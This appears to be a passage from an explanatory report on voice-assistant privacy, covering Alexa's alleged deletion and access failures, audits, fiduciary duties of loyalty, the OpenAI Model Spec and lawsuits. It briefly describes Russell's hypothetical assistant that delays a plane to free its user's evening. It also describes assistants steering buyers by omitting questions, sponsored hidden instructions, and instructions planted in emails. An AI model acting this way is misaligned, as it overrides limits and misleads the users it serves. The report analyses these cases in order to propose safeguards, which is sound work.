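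| Excess staff access | The FTC, in its 2023 complaint | At least a year, from August 2018 to September 2019 | Checks of access permissions and logs |
| Recurring faults in deleting location data | Amazon itself in February 2018; the FTC told the public in 2023 | About four years | Proof of deletion |

The last two rows rest on allegations that Amazon did not admit when it settled. If the dates are right, the public learned of the location faults five years and three months after Amazon first discovered one. Amazon had already detected the problem, so better detection would not have helped those users. American states require companies to tell people when their data is stolen. A similar rule for failed deletions would have required Amazon to notify its customers in 2018.

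The table also contains only failures that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many others there were.

### Tests that outsiders can run

Independent measurement is the cheapest safeguard. The two research teams that measured false activations needed little more than a soundproof box, a loudspeaker and many hours of television programmes. A consumer organisation could repeat their tests after each major software update and publish a false activation rate for every device. It would have to change the programmes each time, because a maker could send its devices fingerprints of a fixed set of test sounds to ignore, as Amazon already does with advertisements.

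Measuring the rate in ordinary homes would take volunteers, but not many. At 2.4 false activations per device a month, 100 homes would produce about 240 in a month. The typical random error in a count is roughly its square root:

√240 ≈ 15.5, or about 6% of 240

Homes differ, so a careful study would use more of them. Still, a few hundred volunteers could supply a figure that the public has so far had only from a lawsuit.

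Reviewers hired by the maker offer weaker assurance. NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute for Google but left out the memory protection that other researchers later broke. Lange argues that outside reviewers should be commercially independent of the developer, with access to its data and monitoring systems and the authority to publish what they find.

Deletion is harder to test, because the evidence sits on the maker's servers. An auditor with access to those servers could open test accounts, speak phrases that nobody else would say, delete them and then search for the phrases. If a fault affects a share p of deletions, the chance that n test deletions all miss it is:

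(1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one deletion in a hundred, 300 tests would miss it only about 5% of the time. Far fewer tests would have caught the leftover transcripts, since Amazon kept them as ordinary practice. But the auditor has to search the right places. Amazon's leftover copies were in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach, so an audit limited to the systems those requests covered would have found nothing.

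Encryption can reduce this dependence on a complete list. A maker can encrypt each user's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the user asks for deletion. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including any that engineers have forgotten. Destroying the key does not affect copies that someone decrypted earlier, for example to train a model.

### Who opened the recordings, and how many were there?

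Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to recordings, but about half of them did not need it for their jobs. Somebody needed to compare the list of employees with access against the list of those whose jobs required it. This would have revealed the problem more quickly than a log of who played which recording.

Logs show whether anyone used the access. Amazon could determine this for the *Garner* plaintiffs' accidental recordings, so it could presumably show users the same information beside each recording in the Alexa app. Users could then see how often strangers listen to them. However, such a log has to link reviewed recordings to accounts, which Apple deliberately avoids doing with Siri.

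Deleting recordings after a short time by default limits the damage when other safeguards fail. With a 28-day limit, the median from Malkin and colleagues' survey, an average Echo would have about 224 stored recordings at any time. That is about 1% of what an employee could open after eight years of indefinite storage.

Automatic deletion uses the same process as the delete button, so if that process misses a storage system, the copies there don't expire either. Short retention also makes Alexa less useful to people who like it to remember things. A sensible default for an agentic assistant would be to keep the details of a task until the task is finished, and to keep anything longer only when the user asks.

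### Keeping advertising out of the advice

Lange takes an order of preference from fiduciary law, which governs people, such as trustees, who look after someone else's interests. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting judgement, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the activity.

Amazon could eliminate one conflict by keeping sponsored products out of Alexa+'s answers. Or it could try to neutralise the conflict by giving advertising and product advice to separate teams, and by withholding data on which sellers had paid from the software that makes recommendations. Lange proposes separating teams in this way, but warns that it works less well for AI than for financial advisers, because a developer may train an assistant on the commercial measure itself, whereas an adviser's commission is separate from the advice.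 If Amazon trained Alexa+ to increase sales, the model could learn to promote whatever sells, even without access to a list of sponsors.

A regulator could check how advertising affects an assistant's recommendations without understanding how the model works. It could require the maker to run the same requests with advertising on and off, and report how often the recommended product changed and how the price changed.

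Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, suggest removing the conflict through the business model. They say a maker should earn money because people use the assistant, not from what it does for them. The maker could include the assistant's cost in the price of a phone or charge a subscription. They acknowledge that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can pay.

Makers have a lot to lose from such changes. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other apps. Meta told investors that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, according to *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (Serwin, Richards and colleagues, 2026). Mobile apps and voice assistants are different businesses, but the figure suggests that companies won't give up advertising data voluntarily.

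### Protecting the people who know

Thousands of people were already reviewing Alexa recordings when the practice became public in April 2019. With legal protection, some of them might have disclosed it sooner, provided that the protection overrode confidentiality agreements and covered contractors as well as employees.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of data protection law, including those who work for contractors and subcontractors. To be protected when they go to the press, workers generally have to report to the company or the authorities first, unless the danger is urgent or they face retaliation. However, the directive would probably be little practical help to a reviewer in Kenya, and makers can choose where to send the work.

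Whistleblowers can also report only what they notice. Any reviewer could see that people were listening, but only an engineer who knew several storage systems could notice that deletion had missed one. Whistleblower protections therefore complement technical audits but can't replace them.

### Records of what the assistant did

When an assistant spends money, its user needs more than an order history. For the $70 headphones, a useful record would include the target price, the shops the assistant checked, the alternatives it passed over and any payment Amazon received for showing the product. If an email led the assistant to act, the record should identify the email, so the user can spot any instruction a stranger planted in it.

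The software around the model should produce this record. A language model can write a plausible reason for a choice that had another cause, so its explanation is less reliable than a log of the information it received. The log should also include the questions the assistant asked, since Li's experiment showed that an assistant can steer a buyer by leaving out a question.

Aguirre and colleagues would also let users or auditors see the goals the assistant is pursuing. Ideally, users could adjust how it balances price, speed and privacy. Seeing the goals would expose some disloyalty before a purchase, when it is still easy to prevent. But detailed records also reveal private information, particularly in a shared account. A partner who can inspect every action can see a search for a divorce lawyer, so the person who made a request should control who sees the record.

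### A duty of loyalty

Each of these safeguards addresses a known practice. Several legal scholars instead propose a general duty of loyalty, which would also cover practices that makers haven't invented yet.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) compares many online companies to doctors and lawyers. Clients can't easily judge or monitor these professionals' work and have to share sensitive information to get help, so the law limits what the professionals may do with that information. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position because they invite trust while keeping their operations secret. He calls them "information fiduciaries", whose duties could be narrower than a doctor's and would depend on the kind of trust they encourage.

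Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) lists three duties: confidentiality, care and loyalty. A company could share data only with others bound by the same duties. Balkin would also have companies accept these duties toward anyone whose data they collect, which for an Amazon smart speaker would include a guest who never agreed to Amazon's terms.

Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, try to specify what loyalty would require. They distinguish two traditional meanings. One is following instructions, as a lawyer does for a client, even when the instructions are foolish. The other is serving a person's best interests, which is why the trustee of a teenage orphan can refuse to buy a sports car and pay for an education instead. They choose best interests, on the grounds that most people online know far less than the companies they deal with.

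The proposed duty would apply when a company invites trust, controls a person's data and online experience, and the person becomes vulnerable as a result. The company could not then design products or process data in ways that conflict with that person's best interests, and it could not use a waiver in its terms to avoid the duty. The strictest version would bind the most powerful companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google.

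A best-interests duty suits retention settings better than purchases. Hardly anyone has a considered view on how many months Amazon should keep transcripts, so a best-interests default makes sense. But someone who tells an assistant to order cigarettes has given a clear instruction, and may not want the maker to decide what is good for them. Richards and Hartzog reduce this problem by limiting the duty to design and data. An assistant that acts for users should probably follow their clear instructions first, and rely on their best interests where they have given none.

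Aguirre and colleagues apply loyalty to assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They discuss a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has promised the same evening to his wife, for their anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. The assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, including consideration for others, but they admit that this wouldn't restrain a user who lacks such consideration. A loyal speaker would help the house seller who eavesdrops on buyers, for example. Bystanders therefore need separate protection, even when an assistant is loyal to its registered user.

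Identifying whom a voice assistant should serve can be difficult. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) propose that the designer first study the setting, then identify the people the system serves and work out their interests. In a kitchen, those people may include a parent who wants to review a teenager's requests and the teenager who wants them deleted.

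Lange would apply the fiduciary duty only where a developer has in effect undertaken to act for the user. The strength of that undertaking depends on what the assistant is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long people are meant to use it. By this standard, the case for the duty is weak for an Echo that only sets timers and strong for an Alexa+ that reads the family's email. Lange adds a duty of care to look for harms that build up slowly, and concedes that this requires the developer to observe its users more closely. A strict duty of care could therefore give makers a new reason to keep conversations.

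### Would loyalty to users conflict with duties to shareholders?

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). As they summarised it in *Symposium*, the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. They argue that the company has little reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers. They worry that calling it a fiduciary would make its business look respectable and distract lawmakers from its market power.

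Richards and Hartzog answer that the law already ranks competing loyalties. A partner in a law firm owes duties to the other partners, but the client's interests can come first. Companies also obey minimum wage and negligence laws that reduce shareholders' profits.

Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* explains that Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets directors pursue profit only by legal means. If a statute required Amazon to be loyal to Alexa users, directors who deliberately ignored it would risk personal liability, even if ignoring it made money. Tuch notes that financial companies have long worked under duties to clients without the paralysis that Khan and Pozen predict.

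The reply rebuts the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible, but it is weaker against the worry about incentives, because a company that profits from disloyalty will look for the narrowest reading of its duty. Tuch concedes that much depends on how the duty is defined and that its advocates need to be more specific.

Khan and Pozen's other arguments also apply unevenly to assistants. They point out that Facebook doesn't need people's personal data to give them access to a network, whereas a doctor needs a patient's data to treat them. An assistant that books a repair is closer to the doctor, because it needs some of the user's data to make the booking. But Khan and Pozen also cite surveys in which more than two thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests. Owners of smart speakers were similarly uninformed about how their data was stored.

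Serwin and colleagues, including Richards and Hartzog, argue that Delaware law already contains a duty of "data loyalty". Directors must oversee serious risks to the company, and a company that depends on personal data is at risk if it obtains or uses the data unlawfully. But directors owe this duty to the company, so an Alexa user whose transcripts remained after deletion couldn't enforce it.

A duty of loyalty to users would help most in court. Richards and Hartzog argue that a breach of loyalty is an injury in itself, so a person could sue without proving lost money or distress. Many privacy cases fail for lack of that proof.

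### What is a written promise worth?

Makers can also commit themselves voluntarily. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. The foundation is "faithfulness to human intent", which means understanding and helping with what people are trying to do. The other four are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

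OpenAI addressed conflicts of interest more directly in an earlier commitment, a clause called "No other objectives" that it described in a March 2026 post. The company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. It also promised never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

That second promise doesn't extend to a shop that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. A shop's hidden instructions could therefore carry more authority than the shopper's. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants can breach the duty of loyalty a human agent would owe.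 Wu and colleagues showed how easily such instructions can work when they got several models to recommend expensive sponsored flights.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

Amazon's record is the best reason for caution. Its "least permission" policy was clear, and the company could easily check its own compliance, yet the FTC alleged that Amazon broke the policy for at least a year. OpenAI's values are much vaguer, and outsiders can't inspect the training covered by its revenue commitment.

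Written promises still have some value. Researchers can test a public statement about a model's behaviour by questioning the model, and a regulator can treat a false promise as deception. Both work best when the promise is specific. For example, an auditor can disprove "We delete every copy within 30 days" but not a promise to care about users.

### The legal tools available in 2026

The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. According to its complaint against Amazon, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. This test could cover a maker that describes its conduct truthfully, which the *Garner* ruling on deception did not. Because Amazon settled, no judge applied the test to the complaint's allegations.

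In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). A subpoena is not an accusation, and the inquiry isn't known to concern voice assistants, but it can produce internal documents that researchers and users never see. The inquiry may be slow. The FTC first demanded information from Amazon about three years and ten months before the Alexa complaint.

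Private plaintiffs are suing under wiretap laws over newer products. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three such cases, all based on unproven allegations.

In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman says she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a SoundHound voice agent. The agent allegedly transcribed the call, took her name and card number, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. She had heard that the call would be recorded, but not that an AI company would use it. Her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company used calls for its own purposes. Amazon's disclosures protected it against claims by its registered users, but SoundHound's may help a caller who never accepted its terms.

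*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns software that takes notes in online meetings without appearing as a participant. The complaint says that Granola advertises this invisibility and relies on the customer to tell the other participants. Federal law usually permits recording if one participant consents, but California requires everyone's consent for confidential conversations. People who join a meeting are in much the same position as guests near an Echo, and those without a Granola account can't opt out of having the meeting's data used for training.

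The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* object that Google switched on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. A judge dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because they hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or explained how it had harmed them. They also couldn't seek an injunction, because they could turn the features off. They have since filed an amended complaint. If other courts agree, an off switch will protect makers from injunctions even if few users find it, and users will need access logs to show what an assistant read.

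A similar lack of evidence may decide a set of Illinois cases over the use of voices in AI training data. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) reports that journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have sued nine companies, including Amazon and Apple. Apple's lawyers reply that the plaintiffs show only that their recordings are on the internet, not that Apple trained on them. Only the companies know which recordings they used, and a record of where their training data came from would settle the question.

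European law already contains several of the safeguards that American scholars propose. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company's default settings must limit personal data to what each purpose requires. This covers how long the company stores the data and how many people can reach it, so it addresses both indefinite retention and excess staff access. The largest fines are 4% of worldwide annual revenue. On the revenue of $380 billion in the Alexa complaint, the maximum would be:

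0.04 × $380 billion = $15.2 billion

That is about 600 times what Amazon paid in 2023. Regulators rarely approach the maximum, however.

The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data from a service the EU has designated with data from their other services. The EU designated Amazon's marketplace and advertising services in 2023, so Amazon seems to need consent in Europe to combine a customer's orders with their Alexa requests. The Act also forbids the platforms to rank their own products above competitors' similar ones on designated services, and its definition of ranking covers an assistant that presents only one result. The EU's AI Act is less useful here because it bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm, and steering a customer to a slightly worse pair of headphones is unlikely to do that.

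### What strict rules would cost

Some of these protections would make the assistants less convenient to use. If every use of data needed a fresh agreement, people would soon tap through the requests without reading them. Aguirre and colleagues make this objection to relying on disclosure, and cite Europe's many privacy notices. Changing a default protects people without interrupting them, which is a good reason to prefer it. Keeping data for only a short time could still slow improvements for speakers with unusual accents, unless makers recruited and paid those speakers to provide data.

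Rules with a fixed cost would hurt small developers most. If a yearly independent audit cost $200,000, a start-up with annual revenue of $2 million would spend a tenth of its revenue on it. Amazon, with annual revenue of $380 billion, takes in that much in about 17 seconds. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to the companies whose conduct prompted the rules.

Richards and Hartzog would avoid this by making a company's obligations roughly proportional to its power over people. But power depends only partly on size. In the audit by Vekaria and colleagues, the browser assistant that collected a Social Security number from a tax form came from a far smaller company than Amazon. Lawmakers could require audits only of large makers and apply to everyone the rules that are cheap for even a small developer to follow, such as not collecting what people type into tax forms.
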